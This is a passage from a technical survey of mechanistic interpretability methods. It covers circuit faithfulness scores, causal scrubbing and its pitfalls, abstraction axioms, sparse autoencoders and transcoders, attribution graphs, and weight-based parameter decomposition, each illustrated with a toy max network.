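f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference between the answer to the original prompt and the answer to the corrupted one, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the whole model.

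Researchers have used faithfulness both to find parts that help with a task and to find all the parts that affect it. Mueller and colleagues score these two goals separately. They run circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the network's edges and plot faithfulness, f, against circuit size. The area under the curve, called CPR, is larger for methods that find helpful parts. The area between the curve and the line f = 1, called CMD, grows with any departure from the full model's behaviour, including doing the task better than the full model does.

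EAP-IG had the best results on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. One of the strongest entries was a hybrid ensemble that averaged the scores of four methods. The table gives CMD, where lower is better.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
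|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Exact patching can do worse than an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

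The two scores can favour very different circuits. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the hybrid ensemble raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, which means that its circuits averaged more than twice the model's logit difference across the circuit sizes. CPR is useful for finding the parts that help with the task, but circuits that score this high do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

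A low CMD does not guarantee that a method has found the right edges either. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit and checked how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. EAP-IG did so 71% of the time, and a variant that averages over activations instead of inputs did so 81% of the time. Exact patching did so 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

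In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ask whether a circuit is specific to its task, which faithfulness scores don't measure. They extracted circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Within a task, the circuits for different prompts were similar. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

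Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Circuits that EAP-IG and another discovery method found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

One reason is that EAP-IG circuits consist largely of MLP blocks, which many tasks share. Treating individual neurons as the parts made the circuits much more specific, but then the neurons that recurred across prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. A claim about a circuit therefore also has to include the size of its parts.

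### Where the work happens, but not how

Even a faithful, complete and minimal circuit doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses. In the max network, the circuit for the whole unit square contains a, b and c, whether we describe the computation as sum-and-gap or as compare-and-select. We can distinguish the two algorithms by swapping activations, but only after we have stated them and matched their variables to the units.

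Conmy and colleagues likewise treat explaining the components as a separate step after finding the circuit. In the indirect-object study, the S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to "John" by signalling either the name itself or the position where it first appears. The same heads and connections could carry either signal. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' activations with those from sentences in which they had changed the name, the position or both. Both signals mattered, but reversing the position signal had more than twice the effect of reversing the name signal.

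The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding an algorithm's variables, and its arithmetic results show that finding a circuit doesn't guarantee finding the variables. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B, EAP-IG found circuits with a CMD of 0.00, which means they reproduced the model's arithmetic almost perfectly. But distributed alignment search for the carry variable in addition reached an interchange intervention accuracy of only 65% in the best layer, so it remained unclear whether the model adds by carrying.

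## Tests for a fully stated hypothesis

Some tests require the researcher to first state what each part of the network contributes, including which parts contribute nothing. This hypothesis determines which experiments should leave the behaviour unchanged. Such tests are more demanding than finding a circuit, which doesn't require saying what its parts compute, or testing one variable of an algorithm, which doesn't require saying anything about the rest of the network.

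The best known is causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022.

### Making every swap the hypothesis allows

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of:

- a computation graph that gives the same results as the network on every input in the dataset
- an interpretation graph, whose variables are the steps of the proposed algorithm
- a correspondence that assigns each variable its own node in the computation graph, with a matching arrow wherever the interpretation has one

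The hypothesis doesn't specify how an activation encodes a variable, but it does imply which activations are interchangeable. If a unit represents the gap between two numbers, its activation on one input should work just as well on any other input with the same gap. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start at the output.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a variable, pick a random input that gives this variable the same value as the reference input does. Use it as the new reference input for that node, and repeat for whatever feeds into the node.
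3. For nodes without a variable, use their activations on a random input.
4. Compute the output from these activations, and repeat for many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

In the max network, the input (3, 1) has a gap of 2 and a sum of 4. The sum-and-gap hypothesis treats a and b as one node that represents the gap. Suppose this node gets its activations from (1, 3), so that a = 0 and b = 2, while c gets its activation from (2, 2), which also has a sum of 4. The output is still (0 + 2 + 4) / 2 = 3.

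Now suppose the hypothesis is that a and b each represent the gap on their own. Scrubbing then draws their activations separately. If a comes from (3, 1) and b from (1, 3), both equal 2 and the output is 4. If a comes from (1, 3) and b from (3, 1), both equal 0 and the output is 2. Half of all draws give one of these wrong answers, so the hypothesis is false.

### What the percentages mean

Redwood Research reported the share of performance that survives scrubbing:

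(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L is the average loss, a measure of error, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The table applies this to the max network, with inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square and squared error as the loss. For compare-and-select, the output unit receives x1 + x2 directly instead of through c.

| Hypothesis | Average output | Average squared error | Performance recovered |
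|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-and-gap | 2/3 | 0 | 100% |
| a and b each represent the gap | 2/3 | 1/48 | 81% |
| Compare-and-select | 2/3 | 1/36 | 75% |
| No hidden unit matters | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0% |

A hypothesis that is plainly wrong about two of the three hidden units recovers 81%, which makes the results for trained networks hard to judge. Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first claim is that two attention heads check that the string starts with "(" and has as many opening as closing parentheses, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two further claims describe how these heads get their information. Combining the first claim with one of the other two recovered 88% or 84% of performance, depending on which was added, and combining all three recovered 72%.

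A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, so its score should be lower. But 72% is a worse result than it seems, because the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, while giving every string the same 26% chance of being balanced would give a loss of 0.57. The percentage is high because the network is very confident, which makes its loss on shuffled answers extremely large.

The method was more useful for improving a hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer language model. The simple hypothesis, that such a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% with a revised hypothesis, in which the head matches three consecutive tokens instead of one, more information passes through from the first layer, and three heads that attend to repeated tokens have a special role.

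One author later wrote, in a comment on the post, that the team had been wrong to think it knew how to interpret these numbers. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but nobody knew whether the lower scores meant "mostly right" or "useless". According to another comment, Buck Shlegeris came to see the method's main contribution as negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Other researchers have had more success with the method on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

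### How a false hypothesis can pass

As with mean ablation, the average output is useless as a score for the max network because it is 2/3 for every hypothesis in the table. Scrubbing changes which activations occur together but not how often each unit takes each value over the whole dataset, so it cannot change the average of a weighted sum of the units.

Errors can also cancel when the score is a loss. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a model that should return 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but instead returns the first bit. It is wrong on half of the four possible inputs. Under the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, which fixes some answers and spoils as many others. The model is still wrong half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance.

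In another example from the same post, a model adds up a list of numbers but always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is 1 or −1, and the hypothesis is that it has no effect. Replacing it at random makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average error is still 2. Such cancellation is more likely when the model already makes many mistakes.

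One remedy is to compare the outputs input by input. In the discussion below the post, people who favoured averaging objected that this would penalise a hypothesis for not explaining random noise in the network. A critic replied that apparent noise might come from a mechanism that has no average effect on the inputs tested but matters on others. The critic's argument is stronger if the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs, because a mechanism with no net effect on the loss can still determine individual answers.

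Redwood Research suggested another remedy, in which an adversary adds the details to the hypothesis that change its score most. In the two-bit example, the adversary could add that the first bit matters when the second bit is 1. Scrubbing must then keep the first bit for those inputs, on which the model is always wrong. On the other inputs it still replaces the first bit at random, which makes the model wrong half the time. The overall error rises from 50% to 75%, which shows that the hypothesis is false.

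A researcher can also look for harmful swaps during the test and sample them more often. This would normally bias the score, but Asiaee corrects for it by weighting each result by the swap's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

Some false hypotheses pass even if no errors cancel. If two features always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing cannot show which one a unit represents. The freedom to rewrite the computation graph is also a problem, because the new graph only has to agree with the network on the dataset. On the unit square, z = a + x2 agrees with the max network, so someone could rewrite the network in this form and pass the test perfectly with a hypothesis that leaves out b and c. Allowing only rewrites that hold for any activations, such as splitting a sum into its terms, would prevent this.

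### Where the tests disagree

Unlike an interchange intervention, causal scrubbing only makes replacements that leave every variable of the algorithm unchanged, so it never has to run the algorithm under an intervention. As a result, a hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing but fail an interchange intervention. Suppose someone claims that a and b together store both inputs, that c does too, and that the output is the larger number stored in a and b. Any replacement must then come from an input with the same two numbers, so nothing changes and the hypothesis scores 100%. But it fails an interchange intervention that runs the max network on (1, 3) with a and b taken from (5, 2), because the algorithm predicts 5 and the network outputs 3.5.

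The reverse can happen if interchange interventions change only one variable at a time, as they did in early work. For example, suppose a network checks whether a number x from 1 to 3 equals 2. It has four identical units, each of which is 1 if x = 2 and 0 otherwise, and it answers "yes" if at least three of them are 1. Under a false hypothesis, the third unit only checks whether x is at least 2, and the fourth only checks whether x is at most 2.

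No single swap can refute this hypothesis, because both the network and the algorithm keep their original answer when one of the four values changes. Causal scrubbing does refute it. When x is 2, scrubbing may take the third unit's activation from an input of 3 and the fourth unit's from an input of 1. Both activations are then 0, so only two units are at 1 and the network wrongly answers "no". This happens a quarter of the time. Interchange interventions would also refute the hypothesis if they swapped both units from separate inputs.

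Scrubbing can mix inputs in ways that even joint swaps cannot. If one unit feeds into two others, an ordinary swap sends both the same new activation, while scrubbing can send each a different one. In effect, it gives every path through the network its own copy of the input. This makes the test stricter, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

A third test, for locally consistent abstractions, checks one step at a time. It requires a translation τ from activations to the algorithm's variables, which leaves the output as it is. For each variable X, with rule F_X in the algorithm and f_X in the network, it requires

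τ(f_X(parents)) = F_X(τ(parents))

The two routes must give the same result for each step separately, and the test doesn't trace an intervention's effects through to the output.

Compare-and-select passes if all the parents' values come from the same input, because W then always identifies the larger number correctly. It fails if W can come from one input and the two numbers from another, for the same reason as before.

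Checking each step also catches made-up computations that the other two tests miss. Suppose we add to the max network a unit that is always 0 and has no effect on the output, and claim that it computes x1 × x2. Swapping the unit's activation changes nothing, so interchange interventions and scrubbing both accept the claim. The local test rejects it because no translation can turn a constant 0 into the product.

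When a test checks each step separately, errors also do not build up from one step to the next. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, while an algorithm does the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. Every step of the algorithm is almost exactly right, but its final answer may be completely wrong. It might still be reasonable to accept the algorithm as an account of how the network works, but not as a way to predict the pendulum's final position.

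### Four axioms from program analysis

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) check both the steps and the output. They borrow from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by tracking a simplified version of their data, such as whether a number is positive rather than its exact value.

They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps. After each step, a function α translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and a function γ translates the variables back into activations. An interpretation then has to satisfy four axioms, each on all but a share ε of inputs:

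- **Prefix equivalence:** after the same number of steps from the start, the algorithm's variables match the network's translated activations.
- **Component equivalence:** they also match if the algorithm does only the latest step, starting from the network's translated activations.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's final output stays the same if the algorithm does all the steps up to some point and the network does the rest.
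- **Component replaceability:** the output stays the same if the algorithm does only one of the steps.

The first two axioms check the internal steps, and the last two check the output. The table compares all the tests in this respect.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | Matching variables in the network and the algorithm | Final output |
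| Causal scrubbing | Activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable | Average score of the final output |
| Locally consistent abstraction | At most the values going into one step | Result of each step |
| Prefix and component equivalence | Nothing in the network | Result of each step |
| Prefix and component replaceability | Activations, using values from the algorithm | Final output |

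Palumbo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that compares two positive numbers by comparing their reciprocals. Suppose we hypothesize that it compares the numbers themselves. Interchange interventions and scrubbing cannot detect the mistake, because any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x. The axioms can detect it, but only if α and γ have to be linear, because otherwise the translation can take the reciprocal.

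The axioms are also weaker than interchange interventions in one way, as the max network shows. Let α recover the inputs as x1 = (c + a − b) / 2 and x2 = (c − a + b) / 2, and set W to 1 if a is larger than b. Let γ convert these values back into the usual activations. Compare-and-select then satisfies all four axioms with no error, because none of the axioms changes W while keeping x1 and x2 the same. Requiring linear translations would exclude this α, since W jumps from 0 to 1.

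### A transformer that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues tried out the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. In this problem, a formula consists of clauses such as "x0 or not x1", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were 32 possible assignments. The transformer was right 99.76% of the time.

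Palumbo and colleagues described the network's computation in three steps. The first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula on particular assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments for each neuron, which becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also represent cases where a neuron stays inactive because a certain assignment satisfies the formula.

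The table shows the resulting values of ε, which are upper limits at 95% confidence. For these steps, the prefix and component versions of each axiom gave the same result.

| Step | Intermediate result differs | Final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, as decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, as lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

Of the two descriptions of the neurons, the decision trees are much better at predicting which neurons are active, but the lists of assignments are better at preserving the final answer. A researcher who tested only the output would therefore choose the lists, even though they describe the network's internal state less accurately.

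The first step has the opposite problem. The algorithm identified the clauses correctly in every test formula, yet replacing the first layer's activations with its results changed 4.2% of the answers. γ uses a standard activation for each clause and average activations everywhere else, so the network must have used information that the list of clauses leaves out.

The good results for the neurons are also partly due to γ. α counts any activation above 0.5 as active, but γ sets the activation to 2. Without this boost, replacing the neurons' activations changed about 25% of the answers with decision trees and 13% with lists of assignments. So the hypothesis that any one active neuron is enough is only roughly right, and the network may sometimes need several moderately active ones.

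To test whether the prefix axioms add anything, Palumbo and colleagues made the first step replace each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this made the list wrong for almost 10% of formulas. The component axioms gave the same results as before for the later steps, because under those axioms each step starts from the network's own activations. Under the prefix axioms, the error in the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

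Even a direct check of the internal steps depends on how finely one compares them. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an earlier interpretation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 by combining sines and cosines. The interpretation satisfied the axioms perfectly when they treated two intermediate results as equal if both had the same effect on the later steps. When they instead rounded the results of the second step to one decimal place, the network and the interpretation's algorithm did not match on any input.

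## What the parts of a mechanism are

A researcher has to choose which parts of a network to swap in an interchange intervention or remove when testing a circuit. This choice can change the result. For example, circuits for different tasks looked much alike when the parts were MLP blocks but not when they were neurons. Neurons, the single units inside an MLP, are the obvious parts to start with because the network already computes each one separately.

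### Why single neurons often fail

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Setting such a neuron to zero disturbs all of these concepts at once, so the effect is hard to attribute to any one of them. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks spread concepts over many units to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons must smear each concept across many of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if their activations can be negative and each concept has its own direction:

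- concept 1: (1, 0)
- concept 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the concept's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only concept 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. The other two concepts are read equally well on their own. If concepts 1 and 2 occur together, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three occur together, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when no concept is present. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at a time.

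In this example, each concept has a direction in activation space, although no neuron stands for a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is roughly the claim that concepts generally have such directions, so that directions are enough to analyse a network. Geiger and colleagues think a definition of mechanism should not depend on this hypothesis, because it might rule out meaningful structure. They prefer to define parts by the effects of intervening on them.

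### Parts that can be set separately

Their definition uses an intervention algebra, which is a set of interventions that behave like setting ordinary variables. It has two rules:

- If two interventions act on different variables, their order does not matter.
- If two interventions act on the same variable, the second one cancels the first.

Replacing a variable's value with its opposite breaks the second rule, because doing it twice restores the original value. A single variable can contain several parts. If a variable holds a whole number, the operations "set the tens digit to 4" and "set the units digit to 7" satisfy both rules, so each digit counts as a separate part.

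Geiger and colleagues define modular features as any set of variables that form an intervention algebra after a reversible translation of the network's variables. Their example is almost the same "x1 and x2" network that showed why distributed alignment search rotates activations, but with the 20-degree rotation in the opposite direction:

- y1 = 0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2
- y2 = −0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

Rotating the activations back gives two features, f1 and f2, which equal x1 and x2. Changing f1 from 0 to 1 means adding (0.94, −0.34) to the activations. This doesn't change f2, so the two features can be set in either order.

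A neuron and a feature cannot both be parts in the same decomposition, because the result of setting both can depend on the order in which they are set. Starting from activations of (0, 0), setting the feature f1 to 1 and then the neuron y1 to 0 gives (0, −0.34), while setting y1 first gives (0.94, −0.34).

The definition therefore rules out some combinations of parts. It also excludes the three superposed concepts, at least under linear translations, because two activations cannot hold three numbers that vary independently. But it still allows many decompositions. In the max network, a, b and c are one set of modular features, and a + b, a − b and c are another. Geiger and colleagues accept that the definition doesn't select the most useful decomposition, and treat which one is most useful as a question for experiments.

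### Features that are rarely active

Sparse autoencoders look for superposed concepts by assuming that few of them are present at once. An encoder E turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths, and a decoder D tries to turn the list back into h. Training minimises

‖D(E(h)) − h‖ + λ‖E(h)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by λ, is the sum of the absolute values of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Geiger and colleagues point out that the reconstruction error is never zero in practice, so the features represent the activations only approximately.

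A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer contains but not how the model computed it. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, while transcoders imitate how an MLP turns inputs into outputs. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

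A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. The largest one for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on a typical token. It predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values on that prompt. The replacement model's outputs then match the original model's exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only on that prompt, because the error terms are different for every input.

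An attribution graph shows how this local model arrives at its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group similar features by hand.

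*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

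Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Some graphs consist mostly of error terms. Others leave out the crucial step because the attention patterns are held fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which the discovery of induction heads had explained.

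### Whether the edges exist in the original network

A replacement model can reproduce every output and still have the wrong edges. The rival model z = a + x2 is a perfect replacement for the max network on the unit square. With inputs 0.7 and 0.4, its edge from a to the output has strength 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. In the max network, the same edge has strength 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and c contributes the rest. The replacement has no error terms that would show its explanation is wrong.

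*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same approach to an image generator, points out that a test of the edges in the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, so the researcher has to test them by intervening on the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues did this by switching off one feature and measuring the effect on others. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also compared the effects of whole perturbations in the two models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the differences grew with each further layer. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore better supported than a long path through the graph.

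Some successful tests also provide less evidence than they appear to. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer agree with the graph's direct effects. They consider changes in the model's actual output, such as a change to "Sacramento", the most important evidence.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but its causal structure is wrong if the original model repeats the computation in each layer.

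### Neurons in disguise

The features may depend on how researchers trained the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active whenever Claude 3.5 Haiku was about to write "during", but none was active on all twelve of their test prompts. Larger transcoders had more specific features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can change between training runs even when the subspaces they occupy stay much the same.

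*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 6–37% of all features, depending on the model's size, but 58–83% of feature activations. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random starting points, had only about 22,000 features in common. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

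They also compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the MLP. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. This is fairly direct evidence against treating the other features as steps in the original computation, although the comparison covers only small input changes.

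Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, because weaker activations are more polysemantic, and added a trained linear correction to the MLP's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did. Without the correction, neurons did worse, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found.

Transcoders are still better than neurons at picking out narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while for neurons this almost never happened. But a feature can detect a phrase well without the model using that feature.

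### Parts made of weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into components, so it needs no replacement model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. The components that an input does not need must also be removable in any combination without changing the output.

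The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It uses derivatives to estimate how much each component matters for an input, runs the network with only the k components that matter most, and penalises any difference from the original output. To keep the active components simple, it also penalises the total rank of their matrices, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can write to. The aim is to minimise the description length of the components that each input uses.

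Each component in that method is as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, needs fewer computational resources because it divides every weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. It also trains a second network to assign each piece c a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every input. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 is left unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be partly or completely removed.

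*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods can recover known mechanisms in toy models, even when the mechanisms are in superposition or spread over several layers. Earlier work had also used the methods to find induction heads in a small transformer and to decompose one layer of GPT-2 small. But nobody had checked whether the pieces survived removals chosen to do as much damage as possible.

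Bushnaq and colleagues added such removals to the training, in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It minimises a weighted sum of five losses, where Δ is whatever the pieces leave out of the original weights and p is a positive constant:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when unneeded pieces are reduced at random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, with reductions chosen to do the most damage |
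| Importance minimality | The sum of g_c^p over all pieces, averaged over inputs |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each piece weighted by log₂(1 + its total g_c^p over the batch) |
| Size of Δ | The squared size of Δ |

The max network shows why removing pieces in any combination matters. One way to divide the weights between the inputs and the hidden units is to have one piece per hidden unit. Another is to use these three rank-one pieces:

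- P adds 2x1 to the input of a.
- Q adds 2x2 to the input of b.
- R subtracts x1 + x2 from the inputs of a and b, and adds it to the input of c.

The pieces add up to the original weights. For example, *a* receives 2x1 − (x1 + x2) = x1 − x2. The table shows what happens on the inputs (3, 1) when some pieces are removed.

| Pieces kept | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
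| P | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| P and Q | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| P, Q and half of R | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Removing R alone gives the wrong answer, so R must have an importance of at least 0.5. If the only test were to remove Q and R together, P would seem to be the whole mechanism for this input.

With one piece per hidden unit, every input needs two pieces at full strength, the one for c and the one for either a or b. With P, Q and R, the importances sum to about 1.61 on average over the unit square. Both minimality losses are therefore lower for P, Q and R, even though R spans all three hidden units. This decomposition also looks more like compare-and-select than sum-and-gap, since P and Q each supply one number and R suppresses the smaller one. The network is the same in both cases, so the losses strongly influence what its mechanism appears to be.

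### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Many of the pieces in attention layers spanned several heads. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces and without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

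| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces failed the requirement that any combination of unneeded ones can be removed. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but this leaves open how much robustness a piece needs to count as part of the mechanism.

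When all the MLPs were replaced, VPD gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective. A stronger point in VPD's favour is that its pieces are parts of the actual weights, so researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

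Two later methods try to make the approach more practical. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* decomposes only the weights used to process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links the pieces of the weights to features in the activations, aiming to make them interpretable and editable.

### Where one part ends and the next begins

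The methods differ in what sets the boundaries between parts, and in what could move those boundaries while the network stays the same.

| Parts | What sets the boundaries | What could move them |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and attention heads | The network's architecture | Nothing |
| Subspaces from distributed alignment search | The researcher's algorithm | Proposing another algorithm |
| Sparse features | The sparsity penalty and number of features | A larger dictionary or another random start |
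| Pieces of the weights | The losses and the training data | Weighting the losses differently |

A neuron's fixed boundaries make it convenient to study, but not necessarily a meaningful part of the mechanism. The learned methods can find parts that cross the architecture's boundaries, but they must assume in advance what parts are like. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, because otherwise it could not be divided into functional units at all.

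Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis and testing it at neighbouring levels. For example, if a single neuron seems to carry a variable, one can check whether the other neurons carry it too. Agreement between methods is also useful evidence. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three separately trained transcoders, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

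## When several mechanisms fit the same behaviour

If two units carry the same signal and either one is enough, removing one of them changes nothing. A researcher who removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Suppose we give the max network an exact copy of unit a, called a2, and let the output use whichever of the two is larger:

z = (max(a, a2) + b + c) / 2

On the inputs 0.7 and 0.4, a and a2 are both 0.3 and the output is 0.7. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 0.7, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.55.

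### What removing one part at a time can miss

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. This is awkward for David Lewis's 1973 account of causal dependence, in which one event depends on another only if it would not have happened without it, because the shattering then depends on neither throw. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers rely on this account without allowing for its known problems.

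In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had missed. We can build this into the max network by letting a2 reach the output only through an extra unit, d:

- d = ReLU(a2 − a)
- z = (a + d + b + c) / 2

Normally d is 0. If we set a to 0 on the inputs 0.7 and 0.4, d rises to 0.3 and the output stays at 0.7. Since a + ReLU(a2 − a) always equals the larger of a and a2, this network responds to every intervention on a and a2 exactly as the previous one does. We have to look at d to see that a2 is only a backup.

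Mueller writes that simple ablations find the main cause in such cases but miss the backup. That holds only if the backup is imperfect. Here, removing *a* doesn't change the output either.

An effect need not depend directly on its cause, so Lewis also counted causes that lead to the effect through a chain of dependencies. But the last event in a chain does not always depend on the first. A hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him survives because he ducked, but not because of the boulder. The max network has the same structure. On the inputs (3, 1), raising x2 to 2 lowers a from 2 to 1, and lowering a on its own would lower the output. But raising x2 also raises c from 4 to 5, so the output stays at 3.

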